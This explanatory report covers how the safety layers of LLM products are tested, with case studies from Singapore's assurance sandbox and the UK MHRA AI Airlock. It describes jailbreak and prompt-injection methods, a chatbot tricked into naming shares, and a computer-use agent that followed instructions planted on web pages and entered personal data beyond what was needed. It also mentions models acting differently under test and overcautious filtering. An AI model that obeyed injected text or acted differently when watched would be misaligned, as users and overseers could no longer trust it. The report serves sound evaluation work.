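# Testing AI safety layers in sandboxes, staged rollouts and early use

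## What is tested, and what a clean result can show

A product built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually has several safety layers, which are parts of the product meant to prevent harm. Its developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what it may do without permission, and have people review some of its work. Users encounter these layers together, so the product's safety depends on how they behave in combination and under real use. Developers test that combination mainly in three ways: in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes have limited consequences; through a staged rollout, in which the product reaches more people or gains more freedom step by step; and through feedback from early users.

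Hospital staff might use a chatbot to summarise medical histories and to get advice on triage, the decision about which patients need care first. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses such a chatbot as an example and lists the parts that these products typically have: a filter on what users type, standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the model itself, a store of reference documents, and a filter on the answers.

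Vertical layers are safeguards built for one field of use. In a hospital's version, one rule might send every mention of chest pain to a doctor, another might check doses against the hospital's drug list, and a nurse might sign off on triage advice. The model's trained refusal to help with violence and a filter that strips identity numbers from answers are horizontal layers, because they apply in every field.

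The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" come from regulation. Lawyers call a law horizontal if it covers all sectors, as the European Union's AI Act largely does, and vertical if it covers one, as the rules for medical devices do. The terms have no fixed meaning in engineering, and the distinction can be unclear. For example, a filter against weapons information covers a narrow subject but may screen every message from every user. It counts as horizontal by the usage above, though a weapons specialist may well have written its rules.

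A hospital could not rely on the horizontal layers alone. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, listed content risks for investment firms, collected test messages, and ran existing open-source filters on them. The filters missed most of the risks, which is unsurprising because general filters screen for hate, violence and similar content. An answer that recommends a share without a sound basis, or passes on confidential news about a deal, can break the rules of the trade in polite language. For much the same reason, François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, treat safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model.

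### How layers fail together

The usual argument for using several layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. If all three miss the same requests, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish these two cases, because each layer catches 90% of harmful requests in both.

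Safety engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and that the result of multiplying the layers' failure rates must be corrected wherever the layers don't fail independently.

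Adding layers increases false alarms, because a harmless request gets through only if every layer passes it. Three independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block about 3% (1 − 0.99³). A hospital whose staff ask 10,000 harmless questions a week would see about 300 refusals, compared with 100 from a single layer. Overlap between the layers' errors would reduce these refusals, although it also lets more harmful requests through.

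Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how independent real layers are for AI agents, programs that act through software tools as well as answering questions. Yang recorded which of 560 harmful actions, of the kind an agent might propose, each layer let through. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text. The others were LLM judges, models that read a proposed action and return a verdict. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. The share that got past both was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the share that got past both was 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they were independent.

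Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. If the layers fail independently, this number equals the actual number of layers. For the two judges it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge it is just over 2. Using a second judge from a different company did not clearly help. This fits with *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda which notes that models from different providers make correlated errors. It leaves open whether an agent's protections fail independently enough for layering to give real assurance.

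The near-perfect score for rules plus judge needs some care because nobody was attacking the layers during the measurement. Yang's formal test also found no link between the layers' failures, but it did not establish that they were independent. A layer that fails differently from another can still perform poorly. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud computing.

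Two further results affect how a developer should read a test of one layer. First, Yang added a pack of cloud rules, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. When the rule layer was combined with any three judges, however, the pack caught nothing new, because the judges already stopped those additional cases. Second, one judge referred 47 of the 560 cases to a human reviewer instead of deciding. Five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these referrals as caught or missed. Counting a referral as caught assumes that the reviewer would make the right decision, and the study had no human reviewers to test this.

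Layers also change what other layers receive. Many products search a document store and attach what they find to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filter models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. For filters that check the model's answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and in a hand-checked sample of 150 changes, 64% were for the worse. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Telling the filters to reason longer, or to take account of the added context, helped only a little. So a hospital that gives its chatbot a library of clinical guidelines may weaken a filter it hasn't changed, and an earlier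 test of that filter on questions alone would not reveal this.

Trouble can also build up along a chain in which every part does what its maker intended. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the bundle as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Separate tests of the database and the classifier could easily both come back clean.

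### Testing the whole and testing the parts

IMDA recommends two kinds of test. Output testing, also called end-to-end testing, treats the product as a black box with all its layers in place and checks whether it behaves as it should on five risks, which range from invented facts to manipulated prompts. In component testing, the tester either tests one part in isolation or switches a part off and observes the effect on the whole product.

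End-to-end tests come closest to what users will experience, but they reveal little about the causes of failures. If the hospital's chatbot leaks a patient's record, the fault might lie in the search tool, the output filter or the system prompt. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends testing components and studying the logs to find out which. Component tests can also uncover faults that a good answer hides. IMDA gives the case of a product that answers correctly although its search returned irrelevant documents; it may get the next question wrong. For a layered product, the switch-off test seems the more useful of the two variants because it measures what a layer adds to the others, which the layers' separate scores failed to predict in Yang's data.

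What testers put into the product matters as much as where they measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a marking scheme, and it covers failures that someone has already thought of. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail and change their approach as they learn. Much of this work concerns two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces what its safety layers should block, for instance by asking for forbidden advice as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, the attack is in material that the AI reads. For example, a doctor might unknowingly upload a referral letter that contains a hidden instruction to mark the patient as urgent.

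Skilled testers usually find failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a crowd-sourced exercise from 2025 that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models in commercial use. A red team that reports no failures should therefore also report how long it tried, with what skills and with what access, so that readers can judge whether the product was strong or the testing was weak.

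### Sandboxes, rollouts and feedback

A technical sandbox is a bounded and monitored environment for such tests. Singapore AISI asks that the sandbox reproduce the tools, filters and memory of the real product. It also asks that the sandbox be isolated enough that a test cannot disturb live systems, which is in tension with the first aim.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe any sandbox by eight components, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). One of their cases is a software agent that carries out tasks in WebArena, a set of web applications that testers host themselves, and ToolSandbox, which supplies tools for the agent to operate. Applied to that case, the letters read as follows:

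- U is the system under test, the agent.
- E is the environment, made up of the hosted applications and the tools.
- B is the boundary that keeps the agent away from real accounts.
- C is everything the testers can vary, such as the tasks, the starting conditions and any planted attacks.
- M is the monitoring, for example a log of each tool call and its effect.
- I is the means of intervention, such as stopping a run and resetting the applications.
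- A is the preserved evidence, including software versions and complete logs, from which an outsider could check the result.
- R is the residual risk, which takes in whatever the set-up leaves out, such as a real payment that nobody can reverse.

Singh and colleagues use a weakest-link rule to decide whether a developer whose agent completes nearly all its tasks may say that it is safe to use with real accounts. The developer first lists the kinds of evidence the claim depends on, then grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. Support for the claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade. This is written L(D) = min e(d), where L(D) is the support for the deployment claim D and e(d) is the grade of each necessary kind of evidence d. For the agent, the records of what happened and the repeatability of the test can both be strong. If the testers left out hidden instructions and irreversible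 actions, the evidence on those points is weak. There is no evidence that permission checks would hold on real accounts, so support for the claim is absent and would remain so even if the agent completed ten thousand more tasks. The developer may still make the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with sandboxed tools.

The rule limits how strong an argument can be. It does not give a probability of harm, and strong grades on every item would not prove a product safe, because the parts may still interact badly. The grade also depends on who draws up the list, since a developer who leaves attacks off it will get a better one. Singh and colleagues require the list to follow from an analysis of hazards and threats, and they forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but in practice only an independent reviewer could enforce that. Another difficulty is that a model may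 behave differently when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a legal requirement waived. It has little in common with a technical sandbox beyond the name. The process produces plans, approvals and reports, and regulators can learn a great deal from it. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation, which needs separate measurements.

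A staged rollout takes place in the real setting rather than a copy, with limits on how many people or actions are exposed. Casper and Mindermann compare this kind of field test with drug trials, which start small and controlled and widen as evidence comes in. The least intrusive version is a shadow test, in which the developer runs a new filter on real traffic and records its decisions while the old filter still determines what gets blocked. This shows how many harmless requests the new filter would have blocked. It cannot show what users would have done next, such as giving up or rephrasing the question, because they never saw the new filter's refusals.

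In a limited preview, a small group uses the product for real, and developers can also restrict what it does. Casper and Mindermann describe a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight, and the system automatically reduces the agent's autonomy after a security event. An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment lets the developer attribute a difference to the version rather than the users, but only for the outcomes measured. In all of these stages, the developer can roll back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Rollback works best when the developer has decided in advance what would trigger it, and it cannot undo what a doctor has already done on the basis of an answer.

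Feedback from users comes in several forms, each with different limits. Ratings show whether people liked an answer, but a tired doctor may well like a confident wrong one. Complaints carry more detail, but they depend on a user noticing the harm, connecting it with the product and reporting it. Usage logs cover everyone, including those who never complain, but record only what happens within the product. The hospital's log would hold the triage advice but not what became of the patient. Expert reports come from clinicians who review a sample of conversations or from outsiders whom a company pays to find flaws (a bug bounty). These reports can catch errors that ordinary users would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they cover little of the traffic.

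### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a test or pilot of n independent trials ends without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each trial has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

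A clean pilot with 1,000 users therefore gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 1 user in 333, on the rate of harm. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the chance that the pilot includes no cases is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The developer would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In a product with 100 million users, the same harm would affect 10,000 people.

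Prompt sets are often much smaller than this. IMDA's guidelines suggest, as good practice, at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. After 50 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and after 200, about 1.5%. For the most serious kinds of content, the guidelines set the passing mark at zero failures but acknowledge that the product may still fail in edge cases. They also estimate that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, which is too low. If trials are independent, 10,000 prompts give about a 63% chance of catching at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

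Yang's data show how a clean result can make a safety layer look better than it is. The rules had been tuned on one of the three collections of test cases. On that collection, which had 129 harmful actions, the rules combined with any single judge missed nothing. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 2.3%. Over all 560 harmful actions, the same combinations missed between 2 and 10, or up to 1.8%, so the bound was not overly cautious.

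Even 3/n is optimistic in most real tests, because the trials are seldom independent. For example, a test might use 1,000 conversations, 20 from each of 50 doctors. A doctor tends to ask similar questions in similar words, so the twentieth conversation adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per doctor and r is the correlation between conversations from the same doctor. If r is 0.2, the 1,000 conversations count as about 208, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.4%. A test set that a program generated from a few dozen original prompts has the same problem.

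Unreported harms loosen the bound further. If the developer hears about only one harm in ten, 1,000 users without a complaint give the same 3% bound as 100 closely observed users without a harm. Developers rarely know what fraction of harms they hear about, so an absence of complaints is hard to interpret. Following up a random sample of users, whether or not they complained, gives a more reliable figure from fewer people.

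Who the early users are can matter more than how many there are, because the bound applies only to people and uses like those in the trial. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic about the technology and more alert to its mistakes than the staff who will have to use it later. If the hospital's pilot left out children, adding more adult patients will not reveal an error in children's doses. The product also has to stay the same, because trials of one version do not simply carry over to the next. Yang requested one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, only a field recorded with each call revealed the switch.

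The rule of three does not cover deliberate attacks. It assumes that requests arrive more or less at random, but an attacker chooses them, keeps trying until one works, and can then repeat it or share it. Yang points out that someone who knows the safety layer's rules can write an action that matches none of them.

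## A job-matching assistant tested with invented candidates in Singapore

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired companies that had built products on LLMs with firms that specialise in testing such products. By May it had matched 17 deployers with 16 testers. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each product had to be live or heading for release, an outside firm had to test it, and the tests had to cover the whole application rather than only the model inside it. The foundation also reports that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in products for outside users. Most tests used data made for the specific product.

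The pilot continued from 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which the AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, offers guidance and allows up to three months for testing. The foundation provides no software environment for the tests and no regulatory approval afterwards, so the scheme is not a technical or regulatory sandbox in the usual sense. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

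Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants agree to publish a case study of their methods, but the deployer and tester keep the results confidential. Outsiders therefore seldom learn how well a product performed. Regulators may observe, though a participant can keep them out.

The sandbox uses IMDA's Starter Kit as its baseline guidance. The January 2026 version has three steps. First, the deployer decides which of five risks apply and sets a passing mark for each. The risks are hallucination (invented or inaccurate statements), bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Next, the deployer or an outside firm tests the product's outputs, then tests components to find the causes of any failures. Finally, the deployer compares the results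 with the passing marks and decides what to fix.

IMDA sets no universal passing mark, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for customer enquiries. That is reasonable, but it means that two products can pass at very different levels of safety. IMDA lists ready-made benchmarks for several of the other risks but none for bias, since each use has its own definition of fairness. It instead describes two tests for bias. A parity test compares outcomes across groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a high score. A perturbation test changes one attribute of a person and checks whether the outcome changes.

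### JobStreet's synthetic job seekers

One of the 2026 tests covered a feature of JobStreet, a job site owned by the SEEK group. When a job seeker opens an advertisement, an LLM compares their profile with the job's requirements and writes an explanation of how well they fit, with advice on how to stand out. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a mistaken explanation might lead people to apply for unsuitable jobs or deter them from suitable ones.

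SEEK set up a separate environment that copied the conditions of the live product. The testing firm AIDX supplied synthetic users, invented people whose data replaced real customers' data. It had an LLM write about 30 candidates for each of three industries (office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism), and staff checked that the profiles were realistic. SEEK then paired the candidates with real job listings from early April 2026. Using invented candidates protected job seekers' privacy and let AIDX control how two profiles differed. However, an LLM told to write a plausible hotel receptionist's profile will probably write a typical one, while real profiles have gaps, misspellings and careers that fit no single occupation.

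AIDX used 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of them to test for hallucination. To measure factuality, it split each answer into claims and checked them against the input data. An answer with four supported claims out of five would score 4 out of 5. To measure consistency, an LLM scored how similar the answers were for different wordings of the same candidate. Neither score covers what the assistant left out, although SEEK had listed missing details as part of the risk. An answer that makes two supported claims but ignores the candidate's most relevant job would get full marks for factuality. If the assistant left out that job every time, it could also get full marks for consistency.

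To test for harmful content and attacks, AIDX put prompts into the summary at the top of a candidate's profile. Its test library covered 20 categories of undesirable content, from defamation to weapons, and ten methods of attack. In one method, goal hijacking, the attacker tries to replace the model's task with their own. The prompts simulated what a malicious job seeker might do. The same model also reads job advertisements, where an employer could hide instructions, but SEEK used genuine listings.

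An LLM scored how far the assistant had followed each harmful instruction, from 1 (best) to 5, and AIDX averaged the scores by category and overall. A serious failure can have little effect on an average. If the assistant ignores 39 harmful instructions and fully carries out the fortieth, the average is still 1.1. AIDX's staff also looked for unusual cases by hand, but this would help only if they acted on each case rather than on the average.

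Asenion, another testing firm in the sandbox, used a stricter rule for Savos, a hiring tool that interviews candidates by chat. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, Asenion stopped testing a risk at the first successful attack and rated that risk as high. If no attack succeeded, it continued until it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 attacks without a success.

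AIDX's harmful-content and attack tests were horizontal, so it could run much the same tests against a bank's chatbot. Its bias tests were vertical because they drew on the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices, under which employers in Singapore should hire on merit. A general filter would probably miss a breach of those guidelines, much as the filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested missed most financial risks.

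Test data can be too general in the same way. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the firm's sandbox test of a tool that answers legal questions. Newer decisions can supersede older case law, and Resaro concluded that a test that ignores this will miss failures a legal expert would spot immediately.

### One bias test, step by step

AIDX tested five categories: race, gender and sexuality, language, the prestige of past employers, and education. It used a counterfactual method, which asks what the assistant would have written about the same person with one attribute changed. Suppose the candidate is a hotel receptionist with six years' experience, and the listing is for a front-office supervisor. A test for racial bias would run roughly like this:

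1. AIDX writes a base profile that gives no sign of her race.
2. It rewords the profile ten times without changing her qualifications, which makes 11 wordings in all.
3. It copies each wording and adds one signal, such as membership of a kompang ensemble, a traditional Malay drumming group.
4. SEEK runs all 22 profiles against the same listing.
5. An LLM compares the answers for the profiles with and without the signal, and scores how much they differ.

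The rewording matters because an LLM's answers vary with phrasing even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the assistant rates the receptionist a strong match for 9 of the 11 unmarked profiles and 6 of the 11 marked ones. If each profile counts as an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 36% of the time. AIDX would need to see the same pattern across many candidates before attributing the gap to the signal.

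AIDX generated about 5,000 profiles for the bias tests from only 10 to 15 candidates in each of the three industries, or 30 to 45 in total. If results for the same candidate had a correlation of 0.2, the correction for repeated observations described earlier would reduce the 5,000 profiles to the equivalent of about 150 to 220 unrelated ones. The test could still reveal a strong bias that affects most candidates, but it would be much weaker evidence about a bias that appears only in certain occupations, especially those outside the three industries.

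AIDX also found bias hard to test for because JobStreet's profiles have a fixed format, so it often had to imply a trait rather than state it. Published research suggests that LLMs readily pick up such hints. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral résumé for each of 100 Singapore job descriptions. They then made versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. They made five versions for each of the eight combinations, which with the neutral original gave 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all. None contained a name, and all the résumés for a given job listed the same qualifications.

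The researchers gave these résumés to 18 models. The models they checked could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). The languages were the main clue to ethnicity. When the researchers removed them, one model's score fell from 0.972 to 0.130.

In one test, each model chose between a marked résumé and the neutral one, so a model unaffected by the markers would give every group a win rate of 0.5. In the other test, the model scored each résumé separately, and all 41 should have received the same score. In both tests, the models favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its decision first did not reliably narrow the gaps, and sometimes widened them.

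The neutral résumés had no section on languages or hobbies, so a marked résumé might win simply because it contained more. The differences between groups are therefore better evidence of bias than the distance from 0.5. Tan and colleagues also tested models directly, without a finished product's safety layers, so their results show that the risk is real for a product like JobStreet's, but not how much of it reaches job seekers.

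### Scoring by language models

AIDX's tests produced thousands of answers, too many for its staff to read closely, so it used an LLM judge to score them, as many participants in the earlier pilot had done. An LLM judge can assess free text, including paraphrases that a fixed rule would miss, and fatigue doesn't affect its scoring. But IMDA warns that judges may favour longer answers, give the same answer different scores on a second marking, and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

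That last problem seems particularly relevant to bias. If a judge associates a prestigious school with ability, it might rate a warmer explanation for that school's graduates as justified by the evidence. LLMs also wrote AIDX's synthetic candidates and the answers under test, so all three stages could share a blind spot. Yang found such overlap among LLM judges, which tended to miss the same harmful actions.

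AIDX reviewed samples of the candidates and the scores by hand, which helped it find faulty prompts before they affected thousands of cases. In the Savos test, human reviewers could also overrule the judge. For JobStreet, the AI Verify Foundation doesn't report how large the hand-checked sample was or how often the staff agreed with the judge. A judge that misses one harmful answer in ten would be good enough to compare two versions of a product, but not to show that serious failures are rare.

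Scoring is even harder when the product returns no answer. The AI Verify Foundation notes that in many applications a crash or a timeout acts as an accidental safety layer. An empty reply doesn't carry out the harmful instruction, so it could get the same score on AIDX's scale as a deliberate refusal. But an engineer may later fix the crash and expose the weakness it was hiding. With logs from each component, testers could tell whether a filter had blocked the prompt or the system had failed.

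A product can also look safe because it misinterprets the attack. This happened with Jingjai, a chatbot that answers insurance and benefits questions for employees of KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank. It is meant to give facts without recommendations. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, the testing firm Vulcan ran 1,276 test cases, which combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four language formats (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters).

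Attacks in Thai written in Latin letters succeeded less often than the others, mainly because the chatbot did not fully understand them. One such prompt still got it to start describing its internal tools and search settings, which could help an attacker plan the next attempt.

Vulcan found that attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, but the rates are not public. If about 10% of attacks succeeded, then with 319 cases in each format, a gap of less than about five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

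An IMDA official says in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) that KBTG's team had expected a routine exercise. But when a tester asked in Thai for a fortune-cookie message with the best shares to buy, the chatbot named particular shares. It also handled prejudice against people from rural areas less well than well-known sensitive subjects, such as Thailand's border dispute with Cambodia. Testers who used only a general list of forbidden topics would probably have missed that prejudice.

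### Strict safeguards and useful answers

The JobStreet test also showed a tension between safety and usefulness. The AI Verify Foundation reports that when safety controls are too restrictive, the assistant may avoid harmful output but become neutral or passive. When a profile contained harmful text, the assistant often continued mechanically with the job comparison instead of steering away from the text. This is arguably not a fault, because a job-matching tool that ignores an abusive instruction and compares the person's experience with the job is doing what it was built to do.

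How much the safeguards reduce the assistant's usefulness is unknown. IMDA recommends checking whether a product is too cautious as part of any test for undesirable content, but AIDX's published test design has no separate measure of this. A security guard who lists firearms training would make a good test case, since a weapons filter might flag this ordinary qualification. Testing a set of such profiles would give a false alarm rate to compare with the attack scores. Without that rate, a developer could improve the attack scores by making the assistant vaguer and not notice that it had become less useful.

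### The cost and limits of the JobStreet test

AIDX spent 40 working days on the test and SEEK spent 4, not counting the cost of computing. AIDX spent 15 days building and sorting the test sets, 10 understanding the product and its input format, 10 on analysis and the draft report, 3 writing the synthetic candidates, and 2 choosing the industries. SEEK spent 2 days setting up the environment and 2 writing code to simulate use of the site. Testers could reuse much of this work for other products with the same input format, but they would have to redo a good deal of it for a product with different inputs.

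The test cost SEEK little partly because it left out the separate system that validates candidates, and JobStreet shows its job-fit explanations only to candidates who pass that validation. If that system wrongly excluded people from one group more often than others, the people it excluded would never see an explanation, however fair the assistant was.

The bias tests omitted age, nationality, marital status and disability. Age is a notable gap, because the dates of a person's education and first job often reveal it. The case study includes religion in one list of tested traits, but excludes it from the detailed test design.

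AIDX also depended on SEEK for its evidence. According to the sandbox's overview, the testing partner runs the tests, but here SEEK ran the profiles through its own system and sent AIDX the results as spreadsheets. Nothing suggests that SEEK altered or withheld any results, but AIDX could not confirm from the spreadsheets alone that they were complete or that the copied environment matched the live one. A tester with direct access, or with logs of the software version used for each answer, could have checked both.

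No real job seekers took part, so the test could not show whether people believe the explanations, or whether a discouraging one stops them from applying for a job they might have got. IMDA suggests pilots with early users and A/B tests to find such problems. JobStreet could, for example, show the feature to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half apply and reach an interview.

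SEEK and AIDX published no scores for hallucination, harmful content, attacks or bias, and no passing marks. The case study can help another company design a similar test, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the assistant is safe or fair. Even published scores might be hard to compare with another product's. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, AIDX's Yifan Jia called for standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which may make results easier to compare, but accrediting a tester does not oblige its clients to publish anything.

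### Agents on government websites

Google and three Singapore government bodies ran a different kind of sandbox for about four months from August 2025. They tested computer-use agents, which see the screen through screenshots and click and type as a person would. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), a summary from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes three tasks: checking government websites for faults, running safety tests on chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

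Agents' actions can be easier to score than written explanations. For the website checks, the testers planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses, and the agent correctly identified them. Because the testers knew where the faults were, they could check the agent's work against a list instead of having an LLM judge its prose.

For the social assistance forms, the testers gave the agent some personal information that the application did not require, to see whether the agent would leave it out. Fintech News Singapore reports that in a significant number of cases the agent entered some of it, and only occasionally asked a person to confirm first. The agent also sometimes misread text on a page as an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites. A test like JobStreet's, which examines only written answers, would not reveal either problem. Neither Fintech News Singapore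 nor CSA's summary gives a failure rate.

The model's default content filters, a horizontal layer, interrupted the chatbot tests by blocking some of the harmful prompts that the agent was supposed to type into the chatbots. The filters worked as intended, but for this use each block was a false alarm. Google and the agencies concluded that developers should allow some controls to be adjusted for testing while keeping safe defaults elsewhere.

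CSA recommends introducing agents into real use in small steps. A person should approve higher-risk actions in advance, but reviewing lower-risk actions afterwards can be enough if they are reversible. With the social assistance forms, it can be hard to separate higher-risk from lower-risk actions. An unnecessary detail typed into a box is easy to delete, but once the applicant submits the form, the agency has the information.

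## Medical AI in the UK regulator's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works directly with makers of medical AI in a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, which began as a pilot in April 2024. UK law treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, under regulations that date from 2002. A product does not gain approval by completing the Airlock. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the aim was to find where the rules fit AI badly, not to assess whether any product complied with them.

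Each project has four stages. In the orientation stage, MHRA staff and the company study the product and the rules that apply to it. They then plan the tests, carry them out, and review the results to draw up recommendations. The tests use up to three environments:

- In a simulation, regulators, clinicians, engineers and others discuss scenarios in a workshop. The product need not run at all.
- In a virtual test, the company runs the product on real or synthetic data, away from patient care.
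- In a real-world test, the product runs in the setting where staff would use it, but nobody bases a decision about a patient on its output.

About 40 applicants applied for the pilot in autumn 2024, and the MHRA accepted five. One became insolvent, and the other four finished the pilot. Applicants for virtual or real-world tests had to bring their own data and test environment, so the chosen companies were probably better prepared than most.

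Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. From 51 applications, the MHRA chose seven products to examine three questions, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026):

- How can a maker define what a generative product is for, and keep it within that purpose? The products were TORTUS, which writes clinical notes, and Numan's AI coach for people on a weight-loss programme.
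- How should makers monitor and update a product after launch? The products were Safe Summarisation, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, Eye2Gene, for inherited eye disease, and DeepX AI, for skin lesions.
- How should makers measure the performance of AI that analyses laboratory samples? PANProfiler Colorectal and Octopath both examine digital images of tissue.

Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through virtual and real-world tests. The other four products appeared only in workshops.

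### Synthetic radiology reports

Philips entered the pilot with AutoImpression, an early-stage feature in which an LLM writes the "impression", the part of a radiology report that summarises the findings. A thorough test needs many reports, including some with abnormal findings that are too rare in real collections. Philips therefore had an LLM write synthetic reports modelled on real ones from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. The project tested whether synthetic reports and an LLM judge were good enough to base a safety test on; it did not test a safety layer inside AutoImpression.

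The MHRA found no existing standard for synthetic medical text, so Philips set its own, under which synthetic reports should read like real ones but describe different illnesses. Software found several diagnosis codes that appeared only in the synthetic set, which confirmed that the illnesses differed. A language model trained on biomedical text gave most pairs of real and synthetic reports a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is the closest match.

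Two radiologists then compared 20 pairs, and one said they could not tell the synthetic reports from the real ones. But MHRA found only one significant correlation between the two radiologists' scores, and it was negative (−0.52). When one rated the language of a real report as more professional, the other tended to rate it as less so. Philips still averaged their scores to check the software. The correlation between the radiologists' and the software's ratings of clinical similarity was 0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.71, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

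The radiologists recorded whether they agreed with the LLM judge's scores for 70 of the impressions. They agreed with 84% of its scores for clarity and 75% for accuracy, but only 65% for completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally recommend.

Philips also planted errors, such as swapping left and right, to make 100 altered versions of real reports and 100 of synthetic ones. This was probably the most useful test for patient safety, because the right answers were known. The MHRA gives no detection rate and says only that the judge needs refinement to better identify clinically significant errors. Philips also ran out of time to assess whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically accurate.

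The MHRA recommended guidance on the quality of synthetic data. It also recommended pass-or-fail rules for serious clinical errors, alongside quality scores. These rules would avoid the weakness in AIDX's JobStreet scores, where the average could be good despite a severe failure.

### A guideline assistant that searches before it answers

She and her colleagues had found that retrieved documents can make a filter less reliable. AutoMedica, another company in the pilot, used retrieval itself as a safety layer. Its SmartGuideline tool answers clinicians' questions by searching guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS). The retrieval is a vertical layer because it depends on a library of British medical guidance.

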